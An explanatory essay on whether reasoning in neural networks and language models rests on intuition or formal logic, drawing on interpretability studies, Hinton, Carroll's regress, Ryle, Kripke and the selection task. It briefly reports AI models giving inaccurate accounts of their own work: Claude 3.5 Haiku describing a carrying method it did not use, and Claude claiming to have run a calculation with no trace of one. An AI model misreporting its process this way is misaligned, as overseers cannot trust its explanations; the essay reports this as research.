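# Does reasoning in neural networks rest on intuition or on formal logic?

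## What the question asks

Artificial neural networks are computer systems that learn from examples. The most familiar ones, large language models such as ChatGPT and Claude, write essays, software and mathematical proofs, and often write out their reasoning in plain sentences. Formal logic is the study of which conclusions follow from which premises, regardless of what the premises are about. Since at least the 1980s, people have asked whether neural networks can reason by formal logic or have only something like intuition, which is judgement reached without consciously applying a rule. The disagreement has lasted partly because "reasoning" can mean the arithmetic inside the network, the method it has learned, or the argument it writes down.

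### Networks, weights and tokens

A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers, with each layer feeding the next. Each connection between units has a strength, called its weight. A unit multiplies each input by the weight of its connection, adds the results and a constant of its own, and passes the total through a fixed non-linear function, such as one that turns every negative total into zero. In symbols, a unit with inputs x₁ to xₙ outputs f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b).

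A neural network learns its weights through training. Training starts from random values, compares the network's output with the right answer, adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. Hinton writes in *Connectionist Learning Procedures* that the goal is for the units between input and output to come to represent important features of the task.

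A language model is a network that has learned to predict text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-4, for example, receives "metaphysics" as "met", "aph" and "ysics" (Millière and Buckner, 2024, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*). Given "The cat is on the", the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities, with "mat" near the top. GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, has 175 billion weights (cited in *Words as Difference Makers*, 2026). Nearly all current language models are transformers, whose layers include a mechanism called "attention". It weighs how much each earlier token matters to the current one, such as which noun an "it" refers to. After training a model to predict text, developers usually train it further, for example on human rankings of its responses, because text that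 is likely to come next need not be true or useful.

A forward pass is one run of the input through all the layers, and it produces one token. The program adds that token to the input and runs the network again. A chain of thought is the intermediate text a model writes before its answer. Later passes can use this text because it has become part of the input.

A single pass through a neural network is pattern processing, because many learned numerical associations act together on the whole input without requiring a stated rule.

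### What makes an inference valid

Formal reasoning derives conclusions by rules that depend only on the form of the statements. The standard example is modus ponens, which concludes "Q" from "if P then Q" and "P". It is valid because the conclusion is true whenever both premises are true. Of the four combinations of truth values for P and Q, only the one where both are true satisfies the two premises.

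An argument's validity does not depend on its subject matter. "If whales are fish, whales have gills; whales are fish; so whales have gills" is valid, although its conclusion is false. "If whales are mammals, whales breathe air; whales breathe air; so whales are mammals" is invalid, although its conclusion is true, because the premises would also hold if whales were air-breathing reptiles. A reasoner that goes by what sounds right will tend to reject the first argument and accept the second.

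A theorem prover is a program that works only by such rules. Suppose it has two facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, and one rule: for any x, y and z, if x is in state y and z is the capital of y, then z is the capital of the state containing x. To find the capital of the state containing Dallas, the program looks for facts that fit the "if" part of the rule, sets x to Dallas, y to Texas and z to Austin, applies modus ponens and prints the conclusion. It would do the same if the names were nonsense syllables, but it would derive nothing without the fact about Dallas.

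In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave the same problem to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by Anthropic. They wrote it as an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model completed it with "Austin". Here the facts were stored in the model's weights, not supplied in the prompt. The researchers traced the computation through "features", patterns of internal activity that respond to a recognisable concept. Activity for Dallas raised activity for Texas, activity for "capital" raised a tendency to name a capital, and the two together raised the score of "Austin". The model also used a shortcut that skipped the Texas step. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, the model wrote "Sacramento". When they suppressed the Dallas features, it named other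 state capitals.

The prover and the network both reach Austin, and the network also represents Texas as an intermediate step. When information they need is missing, the prover stops, but the network gives a related answer, because it always outputs a score for each token, and some token always has the highest score.

### Two traditions of artificial intelligence

These machines come from rival research programmes. *Deep Learning for AI*, the Turing Award lecture by Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, describes them as the logic-inspired and brain-inspired paradigms. Researchers in the first see sequential reasoning as the essence of intelligence, and programmers write both the symbolic expressions and the rules of inference. Those in the second see learning as the essence, so programmers write only the procedure for changing connection strengths.

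Language research had a similar split. In Millière and Buckner's history, one side followed Noam Chomsky, who proposed in 1957 that formal rules could capture the syntax of natural languages, and built rule-based programs such as Terry Winograd's SHRDLU (1971). The other side began with a 1949 memorandum in which Warren Weaver proposed using statistics to translate. For a long time the statistical side had only modest results. It caught up when networks learned to represent each word as a vector, a long list of numbers, with similar vectors for words that appear in similar contexts. In one well-known system, taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen".

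The vectors are the real difference between the two paradigms. In a logical system a symbol has no inner structure, and "Tuesday" resembles "Thursday" no more than it resembles "gravel" until someone writes down a fact relating them. In a network the two weekdays have similar vectors, so whatever the network has learned about one carries over to the other without any further step. Bengio and colleagues take this as a hint that quick, intuitive analogy is the primary mode of human reasoning too, and that logical reasoning in sequence developed much later. It is only a hint, since ease of analogy in networks is a fact about networks. (There is also a purely philosophical route to the same ranking, by way of a regress: a rule cannot tell anyone how to apply it without a further rule.)

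### Hinton's definition of intuitive and rational inference

Geoffrey Hinton defined the distinction precisely in *Mapping Part-Whole Hierarchies into Connectionist Networks* (1990), which a later blog post, *Inference and reasoning*, quotes. He considered networks whose units influence one another until their activity stops changing. To draw an inference, one fixes the activity of some units to represent the premises, lets the rest settle into a stable state, and reads the conclusion from another group of units. The network's knowledge of the subject is stored in its connection strengths, and much of it can affect the result at once. Hinton called an inference made by a single settling "intuitive inference". When a problem is too complex for that, the network must perform several intuitive inferences in sequence, reusing its parts. Hinton called this "rational inference".

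Hinton's criterion for this distinction is whether the assignment of things in the world to parts of the network changes during the inference. He rejects reading it as a distinction between parallel and serial processing, because even a single intuitive inference involves something like a sequence. The network takes many rounds to settle, and the easy conclusions may appear early and help with the harder ones. *Representing part-whole hierarchies in connectionist networks* (Hinton, 1988), a forerunner of the 1990 paper, gives the example of a room containing a picture of another room. Understanding the painted room takes the same knowledge as understanding the real one. If that knowledge is in one set of connections, the network must first assign those units to the real room and later reassign them to the painted one. Hinton found it tempting to identify each such reassignment with one step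 in a "train of thought".

The 1990 paper compares this with an ordinary computer, which can multiply two integers either with a single instruction that uses dedicated circuitry or with a sequence of simpler instructions. The single instruction is fast, but it may work for 32-bit numbers and fail for 33-bit ones. Hinton argues that people take few steps and do an enormous amount of computation in each. Unlike a computer, they can also turn a sequence they repeat often into a single step, so that practice makes a rational inference intuitive.

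The blog post compares a settling to a forward pass. The comparison is useful, although a transformer's signal goes once through a fixed stack of layers rather than circulating until it comes to rest. On this reading, the Dallas answer was probably intuitive even though the model reached Texas first, because a single settling in Hinton's account may also contain early and late conclusions. If the model had first written "Dallas is in Texas", later passes would have had Texas at its own position in their input, available as a premise. This is the closest a language model comes to Hinton's reassignment. Reciting a memorised poem takes hundreds of forward passes but need not involve anything similar, because no stanza has to depend on a conclusion from the one before.

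For networks, an intuitive answer is one that comes without written intermediate steps, and explicit reasoning is laid out step by step in words or symbols. Neither definition requires validity. Hinton's didn't either, so a sequence of settlings can go wrong at every step and still be "rational" in his sense.

Many writers prefer the terms System 1 and System 2, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularized. Antikythera's *Generality* gives their usual descriptions, with System 1 as fast, automatic, effortless and unconscious, and System 2 as slow, effortful, logical and conscious. It compares System 1 to a chatbot that answers at once and System 2 to one that writes a chain of thought first. Some evidence supports the comparison. On tests from human psychology, models without a chain of thought tend to take the same mental shortcuts as people.

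Labels such as "System 1" and "System 2" group properties that don't always occur together. A chain of thought is slower than an immediate answer, but that does not make it logical, and whether anything in a network corresponds to effort or consciousness is a separate question. *Reasoning on a Spectrum* (Ziabari, Ghazizadeh and colleagues, 2025) shows how loosely these labels can be used. The researchers wrote 2,000 questions, each with a "System 1" answer that follows a common mental shortcut and a "System 2" answer that deliberates, and trained two small models to prefer one style or the other. The deliberating models did better at arithmetic and symbol puzzles, and the intuitive ones did better at common-sense questions. Accuracy changed smoothly as the researchers varied the mix of training answers. This is a real finding about styles of answering, but the study does not compare a single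 forward pass with many. The researchers had adjusted both kinds of answer to a little over 80 tokens, so even the "fast" answers took dozens of forward passes and could contain written reasons.

### Three questions about one sum

People arguing about whether networks "really" reason tend to mix up three questions. The hardware question is what operations the machine carries out. The procedure question is what method the network has learned to carry out with those operations. The validity question is whether the reasoning the network writes follows from its premises.

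A small sum shows that the answers can differ. Lindsey and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku add 36 and 59 within the forward pass, and the model answered 95. The hardware multiplied and added numbers, as it does for any input. The procedure they found had two parallel paths. One estimated the total by adding something near 36 to something near 60 to get something near 92. The other found the last digit using what amounts to a memorised table, in which a 6 and a 9 give a 5. Together they gave 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. When asked how it had got the answer, the model wrote that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens.

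Every step of that explanation is arithmetically correct, but as far as the researchers could tell, it does not describe how the model did the sum. They suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to do them through direct adjustment of its weights during training.

The researchers inferred this procedure from a simplified stand-in for the model, and they report that their method gives satisfying results for about a quarter of the prompts they try. For this sum, however, they were able to test part of the procedure by intervening. The same last-digit table appears when the model predicts the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which again amounts to adding 36 and 59. When they replaced the table's 6-and-9 entry with a 9-and-9 entry, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the table determines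 the year's last digit.

Other networks have learned to add in other ways. *Carrying over algorithm in transformers* (2024) describes small transformers that learned something close to the school method. They add the digits in each column, determine which sums reach ten, find where a carried one belongs, and add it. A particular part of the network handles each step. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) examined 29 small, accurate models and found the same algorithm in all of them, though implementation details varied. The hard cases are sums like 555555555 + 444444448, where a single carry runs through every column. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) finds signs that in Qwen3-4B, a larger general-purpose model, the column sums and carries emerge together at around layer 24 of 36, whereas a child would work from right to left.

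All of these networks are transformers. Their architectures are the same in every respect that matters here, so architecture cannot determine whether a network carries the one when it adds.

The remark that a language model is "only matrix multiplication" is nearly right about the hardware, but it leaves the procedure open. A layer's weighted sums amount to multiplying a list of numbers by a table of weights, called a matrix. The remark leaves out the non-linear functions between the layers, without which the whole stack would collapse into a single multiplication. The same operations can carry out different procedures, including exact logic. For example, a unit might have two inputs that are each 0 or 1, both with a weight of 1, and fire when their sum plus a constant is above zero. With a constant of −1.5, it fires only if both inputs are 1, which is the logical "and". With a constant of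 −0.5, it fires if either input is 1, which is the logical "or".

Millière and Buckner use the term "Redescription Fallacy" for the mistake of inferring that a system lacks some capacity because its workings can be described in simpler terms. A piano can be described as a set of hammers striking strings, but it still produces harmony. A critic who says that a neural network does "only matrix multiplication" also needs to show that nothing made of matrix multiplications could carry out the procedure in question. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) adds that the phrase "just a next-token predictor" already goes beyond a purely mechanical description, since it mentions what the calculations are for, and that the same kind of reason supports describing the system at still higher levels.

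None of this shows that a given network has a good procedure. Defenders can overreach by treating correct answers as proof of one. In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation, with faultless behaviour, only by looking up replies that a very large team prepared in advance. To learn what procedure a network uses, someone has to examine its internals and change them.

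Finding out what a network computes with is difficult even for addition. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, studied Olmo-3-7B, an open model with published checkpoints from different stages of its training. He could read the carries off the model's internal activity with simple statistical tests. He then tried to switch a carry between 0 and 1 to see whether the answer changed to match. On 64 test pairs, one method produced the predicted answer 12.5 per cent of the time at the final checkpoint and 1.6 per cent at an early one, and another method never did. So a network may contain information without using it, in that form, to compute its answer, although Dalton allows that his interventions may have missed the right place.

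His other result makes it harder to separate procedure from text. He had each checkpoint answer after reading chains of thought written by the others, and the chains from the final checkpoint raised accuracy for every checkpoint that read them. A chain that a model writes before its answer is part of the procedure, because later passes use it. Haiku wrote its account of the carried 1 after the answer, so the account could not have contributed to it. Even a chain that comes first may contribute little. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude, when given a cosine too hard to work out, sometimes wrote that it had run a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one.

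The validity question is the easiest of the three to settle because it needs no access to the network. Anyone can check the written steps, and if they are in a suitable formal language, a proof checker such as Lean can do it, accepting the proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. A proof that passes is valid regardless of what produced it, so passing doesn't show how the network found it.

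### Instructions and professed values

Conduct provides an example similar to the sum. A stated instruction is a directive that someone has given a system in words and that the system can repeat. For example, a shop might tell a model to discuss only the shop's own products. A professed value is a principle the system says it holds when asked, such as honesty. The two can conflict, as when a customer asks whether a kettle the shop sells is cheaper elsewhere.

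The instruction and the professed value also come from different places. The instruction is normally in the input, where each forward pass can use it and anyone can compare the model's conduct with the text. The professed value is an output of the model and results from how training changed the weights. It may describe what governs the model's conduct, or it may be a plausible account that the model learned from people describing themselves and that doesn't match the actual process, much like Haiku's explanation that it adds by carrying the 1.

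If a capable system applied its stated rules by formal logic, people could predict its behaviour by working out what those rules imply. Predicting a system that acts from learned associations, which its instructions and professed values only partly shape, depends much more on how it has behaved in similar cases and on what researchers can find inside it.

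## Arguments that explicit reasoning rests on intuition

The philosophical argument for putting intuition before logic is a regress argument. If applying a rule always required a further rule, nobody could ever finish reasoning. People do finish, so some part of reasoning must work without stated rules. The regress alone doesn't justify calling that part intuition, and most of the evidence that might justify it comes from experiments on people.

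### Carroll's regress

The best-known version comes from Lewis Carroll, the Oxford mathematician who wrote the *Alice* books. Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), imagines the two characters discussing a step from Euclid. Achilles writes two premises and a conclusion in his notebook:

- A: things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: two sides of a certain triangle are both equal to the same thing.
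- Z: those two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not that Z follows from them. Achilles asks it to accept a further statement, C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts C but still asks why it must accept Z. Achilles can only reply that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, and the Tortoise accepts this too, as D. When Achilles protests that the Tortoise must now accept Z by logic, the Tortoise has him write that down as E. Months later they are still adding statements, and the Tortoise expects several million more.

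Abeles and Moktefi (2017), in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, an introduction to the dialogue, note that it drew no reply in Carroll's lifetime, although philosophers of logic now treat it as a classic. Carroll left the moral to the reader. The usual reading goes like this:

1. Suppose that nobody can draw a conclusion without first consulting a statement of the rule that permits it.
2. Consulting the statement only adds it to the list of things the reasoner accepts. Getting from the longer list to the conclusion is another inference.
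3. By the supposition, that inference needs a rule of its own, and so does the next one, without end.
4. Nobody can consult infinitely many statements.
5. People do finish inferences.

So the supposition is false, and people take some steps without consulting a rule. The same argument applies if they consult the rules unconsciously, because an endless series of consultations would still never finish.

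The theorem prover that worked out the capital of the state containing Dallas shows why step 2 holds. It stored its facts about cities as data, but it applied modus ponens because its program made it do so. If a programmer deleted that part of the program and instead added the sentence "if P is true, and 'if P then Q' is true, then Q is true" to the data, the prover would have no means of using it. It would never print "Austin", however many such sentences the programmer added.

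Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, applied Carroll's point to minds in general in *Created Already in Motion* (2008). In his terms, the Tortoise lacks a "dynamic", a process that adds Y to a mind's beliefs when the mind already believes X and "if X then Y". A rock has no such process, so no argument can persuade it. The regress doesn't restart with dynamics, because a dynamic happens in a mind without a second dynamic telling the mind to run it.

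Yudkowsky then makes the same point about action, using the invented word "fuzzle" for something like "morally right". A mind may believe that pulling toddlers off train tracks is fuzzle, and that there is a toddler on the tracks, and still do nothing. To act, it also needs a process that turns beliefs about what is fuzzle into movement. Adding the belief that one ought to do fuzzle things doesn't help, because the mind would need the same process to act on that belief.

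Likewise, an instruction in a system's input can affect what the system does only if it already tends to act on instructions. A developer can strengthen or direct that tendency by adding "follow the instructions above", but the sentence can't create it.

### Knowing a rule and knowing how to use it

The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle extended the puzzle from logic to everything people do intelligently. Ryle (1945), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, argues against "the intellectualist", who thinks an action is intelligent because the person first considers the right propositions, such as rules or maxims, and then puts them into practice.

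Ryle imagines a clever chess player who teaches a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent memorises them all but still plays badly. He may not think of the right maxim when he needs it, or he may not see that it fits the position or how to apply it. Ryle also describes a pupil who understands the premises and conclusion of an argument but can't see that the conclusion follows. The teacher tells him that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. The pupil recites this too, but still can't see it. Ryle credits the example to Carroll and says he has met no successful attempt to solve the puzzle. He argues that "knowing a rule is knowing how". On this view, knowing a rule of inference means being able to make the inference, rather than having one more fact.

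Carroll's Tortoise has only one rule to apply, and he and Achilles agree on which one it is, whereas Ryle's chess player has hundreds, and most of the difficulty lies in choosing among them. People can also consider a maxim well or badly, and if doing it well required considering another maxim first, nobody could ever start. *Acting Automatically* (Hertzberg, 2023) gives an everyday example. Using an instruction manual takes skill, since the reader has to know what a screwdriver is and how to use one. If every skill came from instructions, using the manual would require another manual.

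Ryle treats the person who knows moral maxims but fails to live by them as a special case of the same problem. He sees no paradox in a say-do gap, a difference between what someone says they ought to do and what they do, because reciting a principle and acting on it are separate skills, and a person can have either without the other.

Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson published the best-known reply in 2001. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* sets out the two premises they attack, which are that whoever performs an action uses knowledge of how to perform it, and that whoever uses knowledge of a fact must contemplate it. Together, they imply that if knowing how to do something were just knowing facts, every action would require contemplating a fact. Contemplating is also an action, so it would require contemplating another fact, and so on.

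Stanley and Williamson answer that the first premise is true only of intentional actions. A clown who tumbles on purpose uses knowledge of how to tumble, but someone who trips by accident doesn't. Contemplating a fact need not be intentional either. A driver who sees a red light brakes because the light is red, without setting out to think about that fact. If contemplation can happen unintentionally, it doesn't require knowing how to contemplate, and the regress stops. They also use an example from the philosopher Carl Ginet against the second premise. A person leaving a room turns the knob and pushes, acting on the knowledge that this opens the door without putting it into words, even silently.

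Ryle's defenders have not accepted this. Noë (2005), in *Against intellectualism*, points out that people may contemplate a proposition unconsciously and still be doing something, so their not noticing it proves little. He adds another regress that he thinks remains unanswered. To grasp a proposition, a person must understand the concepts in it. Understanding some concepts may consist in grasping further propositions, but this can't be true of all of them. His example is the concept of red. Understanding it probably consists in being ready to apply it to things that look a certain way. Julia Tanney, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That*, objects that calling the inner steps automatic doesn't explain why they so often come out right. Stanley, however, argues that if using knowledge of facts is an action that needs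 know-how, then so is using know-how, and Ryle's own view leads to a regress.

This dispute is about whether know-how is a kind of factual knowledge. It matters less to whether explicit reasoning rests on something other than stated rules, because the two sides nearly agree on that point. Stanley and Williamson stop the regress by holding that a piece of knowledge can move a person to act automatically, as when the driver brakes without consulting anything, and Carroll's argument requires only this kind of automatic action.

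### "Plus" and "quus"

Ludwig Wittgenstein raised a related problem in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). People can interpret any rule in more than one way, and they can do the same with any interpretation, because it is also a form of words. In a passage that *An architectural requirement* (2011) discusses, he compares running out of justifications for following a rule in a certain way to digging until the spade hits bedrock and turns. *Philosophical Investigations* also contains the remark, quoted in the lecture notes *Ludwig Wittgenstein Investigations*, that a person who obeys a rule obeys it "blindly".

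Saul Kripke turned the problem into a precise puzzle in 1982. Suppose a person has never added a number as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, they answer 125. A sceptic says that the answer should have been 5, because by "plus" the person has always meant a different function, "quus". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* gives its definition, with ⊕ as the sign for quus:

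x ⊕ y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x ⊕ y = 5, otherwise

Every sum the person has done fits both functions. The sceptic admits the suggestion is wild, but asks what fact about the person makes it false.

Saying that the person learned a general rule, such as counting out two heaps and then counting them together, doesn't answer the sceptic, because all their past uses of "count" might also fit some deviant function. Saying that they are disposed to answer 125 doesn't work either. A person's dispositions are finite, since some numbers are too long to read in a lifetime, so the sceptic can redefine quus to differ from addition only beyond that point. People are also disposed to make mistakes, and a fact about what someone will answer doesn't settle what they ought to answer, as a rule does.

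Kripke concludes that no fact about an individual settles whether they mean addition by "plus". On the solution he finds in Wittgenstein, other people can properly say that someone means addition if enough of that person's answers agree with theirs. Bloor, a sociologist of knowledge, reads Wittgenstein similarly. On his reading, people may use some rules to interpret other rules, but eventually they just act, and whether the action is correct depends on whether it agrees with what other rule-followers do. Many philosophers reject Kripke's conclusion. Some hold that a better account of dispositions can answer him, and others that meaning something is a basic fact that needs no further explanation.

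Carroll asked how anyone gets from a rule to an action. Kripke asks what makes an action the right one for a given rule, and his question applies to every rule-follower, including machines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) lists several answers that Kripke rejects, including the idea that the person contains a machine whose workings embody addition. He objects that a real machine gives a finite number of answers and sometimes breaks down. Someone can classify a strange answer as a breakdown, rather than the correct value of another function, only if they already know which function the machine is supposed to compute.

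Kripke's problem has a practical version for neural networks. Any finite set of training sums fits addition, but also countless functions that differ from addition on longer numbers. An engineer can rule out some of these functions by testing the network on longer numbers, which makes the practical problem milder than Kripke's, but no number of tests can rule out all of them.

### A computer chip also acts without consulting a rule

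These arguments establish that some part of every reasoner must act without explicit instructions, but that part need not be intuition. A computer chip, for example, adds two numbers without looking up any rules. Voltages go in, transistors switch, and the sum comes out. The sum is exact, and it doesn't depend on what the numbers stand for.

de Sousa (1991), in *Does the Eye Know Calculus?*, connects this directly to Carroll. No system can turn every rule it conforms to into an explicit premise, and that includes every computer. A program runs because some parts of the machine just work in a certain way, and they do so because of laws of nature. Nobody programmed them to obey those laws. De Sousa cites the philosopher Robert Cummins, who separates carrying out a procedure from containing a description of it. On Cummins's account a cook may carry out a recipe that exists nowhere, in the cook's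 head or outside it. An outsider can write the recipe down, and it will correctly describe what the cook does, but no written recipe caused the cooking.

So the prover's modus ponens is ultimately not guided by a stated rule, as Carroll's argument requires, but it is still formal, because it rests on circuits that carry out logical operations like "and" and "or". If "intuition" meant any process not guided by a stated rule, the chip's operation would count as intuition, and so would a stone's fall. The interesting claim is that explicit reasoning rests on pattern processing. The regress doesn't support that claim, because it would stop equally well at a chip, a brain or a neural network.

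Ryle's version of the argument is slightly stronger, since people tend to choose the right maxim for a chess position by feel. But a machine can match rules to cases without judgement when the conditions for using a rule are themselves formal. Chess programs that chose their moves with hand-written formulas were beating grandmasters before neural networks became dominant in computer chess.

The case for intuition is stronger when the rule is in ordinary language. To apply the rule "don't sell knives to anyone who seems to be a danger to others", people first have to recognise who seems dangerous, and no one has managed to define that by the form of a sentence. De Sousa makes a similar point about evidence. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, leading defenders of the view that thought consists of operations on symbols, conceded in 1988 that nobody has a formal logic of evidence, though they didn't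 regard this as a special difficulty for their view. De Sousa suggests that so many attempts to develop one may have failed because people don't use formal principles to weigh evidence.

He adds the case of riding a bicycle, where the rule is known. To stay upright, a rider should steer so that the curvature of the path is proportional to θ/v², where θ is the angle of imbalance and v is the speed. Hardly any cyclist knows this formula, and learning it would not help a beginner. This makes it likely that much of human skill rests on something other than stated rules. But it only shows what has worked for people so far, and doesn't rule out that someone will one day write an exact procedure for weighing evidence or recognising danger.

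### The selection task

If a mind's reasoning rested on formal logic, it should find an argument equally easy whatever the subject. Psychologists have tested this on people for decades, most often with a puzzle that Peter Wason devised in 1966.

In a common version, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to say which cards one must turn over to test the rule "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other." The answer is E and 7, because an odd number behind the E or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Nothing behind the 4 could break it, because the rule allows consonants to have even numbers.

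In 1970, Philip Johnson-Laird and Wason pooled the results of several experiments with problems of this form. Of 128 participants, 5 (4 per cent) chose the correct pair. The most common choice, made by 59 participants (46 per cent), was the equivalent of E and 4, the two cards that the rule mentions. Another 42 (33 per cent) chose only the equivalent of E.

In a 1982 experiment, Richard Griggs and James Cox changed the subject matter by asking students in Florida to imagine checking that people in a bar obeyed the law. The rule was that anyone drinking beer must be over 19, and the cards read "drinking a beer", "drinking a Coke", "22 years of age" and "16 years of age". Of 40 students, 29 correctly chose the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, but none of the 40 solved an abstract version.

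This large content effect is hard to reconcile with the idea that people apply the rules of logic to the bare form of the problem. However, some of the difference may come from a change in the task rather than from familiarity with bars. In the letters version, people check whether a rule is true, while in the bar version they take the rule for granted and look for people who are breaking it. Under either explanation, the students were responding to more than the rule's "if-then" form.

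These results are about people and don't extend to reasoners in general. The theorem prover would solve both versions equally easily once someone had written them in its notation. Language models also show content effects, but establishing that takes separate experiments.

### Judging reasons by intuition

Few people solve the letters version, but most can follow the explanation. Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber build on this in *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), where they argue that human reason is itself a kind of intuition about reasons. A person who hears "turn over the 7, because there might be a vowel behind it" sees that this is a good reason without deriving that from a theory of good reasons. Trying to derive it would lead to Carroll's regress. On this account, people reason explicitly by stating reasons one after another and judging by intuition whether each supports its conclusion.

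Mercier and Sperber also think that this ability evolved for arguing with other people. If so, people should be lazy about checking their own reasons and more demanding with the reasons of others. Results on the selection task fit this prediction well. David Moshman and Molly Geil found in 1998 that 9 per cent of individuals solved it alone, but 75 per cent of small groups did after discussion. People working alone seem to keep a wrong answer that they would give up if someone else asked about the 7.

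Emmanuel Trouche, Mercier and colleagues tested the idea more directly in 2016. People solved simple reasoning problems and wrote down their arguments. Later they judged arguments presented as other people's, one of which was actually their own. Of those who didn't notice, more than half rejected the argument they had given a few minutes earlier. If they had been checking only its formal validity, they would have judged it the same way both times.

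There is good evidence that people accept reasons intuitively, and that their acceptance depends on things other than logical form. Mercier and Sperber's evolutionary account gives no reason to extend this to machines, which did not evolve by arguing in groups. Even for people, the fact that a judgement is intuitive does not by itself rule out an exact logical mechanism. By "intuitive" Mercier and Sperber mean that the person does not see how they reached the judgement, and a hidden logical mechanism would produce judgements like that too. The experiments count against such a mechanism because people's verdicts vary even when the logic stays the same.

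### Logical intuitions

The psychologist Wim De Neys argues that people have fast intuitions about logic, as well as slow logical reasoning. In the usual account of System 1 and System 2, logic belongs to the slow System 2.

Some of his evidence comes from people who get the answer wrong. In a typical problem, a valid argument has an unbelievable conclusion, like the argument that whales have gills because they are fish. People who wrongly reject it tend to be slower and less confident than when belief and logic lead to the same answer, so they seem to notice that something is wrong.

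In experiments by Bence Bago and De Neys (2017), people answered each reasoning problem twice. They gave the first answer within a few seconds while holding a pattern of dots in memory, which leaves little capacity for deliberate thought, and the second with as much time as they wanted. In most cases, people who ended with the correct answer had already given it the first time. This is evidence that logic doesn't depend on slow thinking, because correct answers should then have appeared mostly at the second attempt.

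One explanation is practice, which according to Hinton can make a rational inference intuitive. An adult has met thousands of simple "if" sentences and may no longer need to work through them. If this explanation is right, logic that was once explicit has become intuitive, and material can move in both directions between the explicit and intuitive layers.

Omid Ghasemi and colleagues proposed another explanation in 2022. They argued that people respond not to logic but to surface features that usually go along with validity, such as a conclusion that repeats the wording of a premise. They found similar effects for invalid arguments that shared those features. If they are right, the apparent fast logic is pattern processing that happens to agree with logic on the usual test problems.

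Both explanations are compatible with the idea that people's explicit reasoning starts from intuitive judgements. They differ on how reliable those judgements are for unusual problems, where the surface features suggest a different answer from the logic. De Neys's results come from people, mostly educated adults solving short problems, so they can't show whether a network has logical intuitions.

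### Hinton's analogy machines

Hinton has made the boldest version of the claim in talks and interviews, arguing that people are analogy machines with a thin layer of reasoning on top. He gives his reasons in his interview with Mounk, *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*.

One argument uses Hinton's example of choosing between two absurd statements, that all dogs are female and all cats are male, or that all dogs are male and all cats are female. Hinton says that most men in his culture immediately find the second more natural, though he adds that it is less obvious to women. Logic cannot explain the preference, since both statements are false. Hinton explains it by saying that a word activates a large set of features, and for these men the features of "cat" overlap more with those of "woman" than with those of "man".

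The example shows that people have strong judgements that don't come from logic, but it can't show that their logic depends on them, because logic has no role in the example.

His other reason is historical. Researchers in the logic-inspired tradition started with reasoning, which seemed the distinctively human ability, and made slow progress. Researchers who started with perception and movement, which people share with other animals, eventually got further, and reasoning came later. Evolution seems to have followed the same order. But an earlier ability isn't necessarily the foundation of a later one. Walking came before arithmetic, for example, but arithmetic doesn't depend on it. The history is stronger evidence about how to build a capable machine than about what any given inference consists of.

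Hinton himself doesn't think that intuition is enough. In the same interview he describes how programs such as AlphaZero learn chess. One network judges how good a position is and another suggests moves. The program then looks ahead to see how the opponent could reply and whether the move leads to trouble. When a move that seemed good keeps leading to losses, training adjusts the network that suggested it. He compares looking ahead to conscious, explicit reasoning, and says that people also use reasoning to tune their intuitions. For example, a five-year-old may feel sure that there is a biggest number, then think of adding one to it and give up the idea.

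A small amount of explicit reasoning can therefore override the intuition it rests on. AlphaZero's look-ahead also depends on the rules of chess, which its programmers supplied as exact code. Its explicit reasoning thus rests partly on learned intuition and partly on formal rules, even though Hinton uses the system to explain the role of intuition.

The "analogy machine" claim is about people. Hinton thinks language models resemble people at an abstract level, because both learn by adjusting connection strengths, but he says it is a huge open question how similar the two kinds of learning are. Evidence about one may therefore not apply to the other.

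### Slow thinking as a sequence of fast steps

A more modest argument is that slow thinking consists of fast steps in a row. Someone might work out 2¹⁰ by doubling from 2 to 4 to 8, up to 1,024. The calculation is deliberate, but each easy doubling comes to mind, and the person can't observe how. A programmer who has seen 2¹⁰ many times gets 1,024 in one step. Hinton builds this idea into his definition of rational inference as several intuitive inferences in sequence.

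The claim that explicit reasoning rests on intuition is plausible for people but hard to prove, since nobody can yet inspect every step in a line of thought. For language models it is true by construction, because each token in a chain of thought comes from a forward pass, and a forward pass is pattern processing. This holds whatever turns out to be true of people, and establishing it doesn't require a regress argument.

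But the chip also runs a sequence of fast steps, so the important difference is how reliable the steps are. Suppose a chain of reasoning has n steps, each step is right with probability p, and errors are independent and never corrected. The whole chain is then right with probability pⁿ. For 100 steps, that is about 37 per cent if p = 0.99 and about 99 per cent if p = 0.9999. A chip's steps are so reliable that it can run billions of them without trouble.

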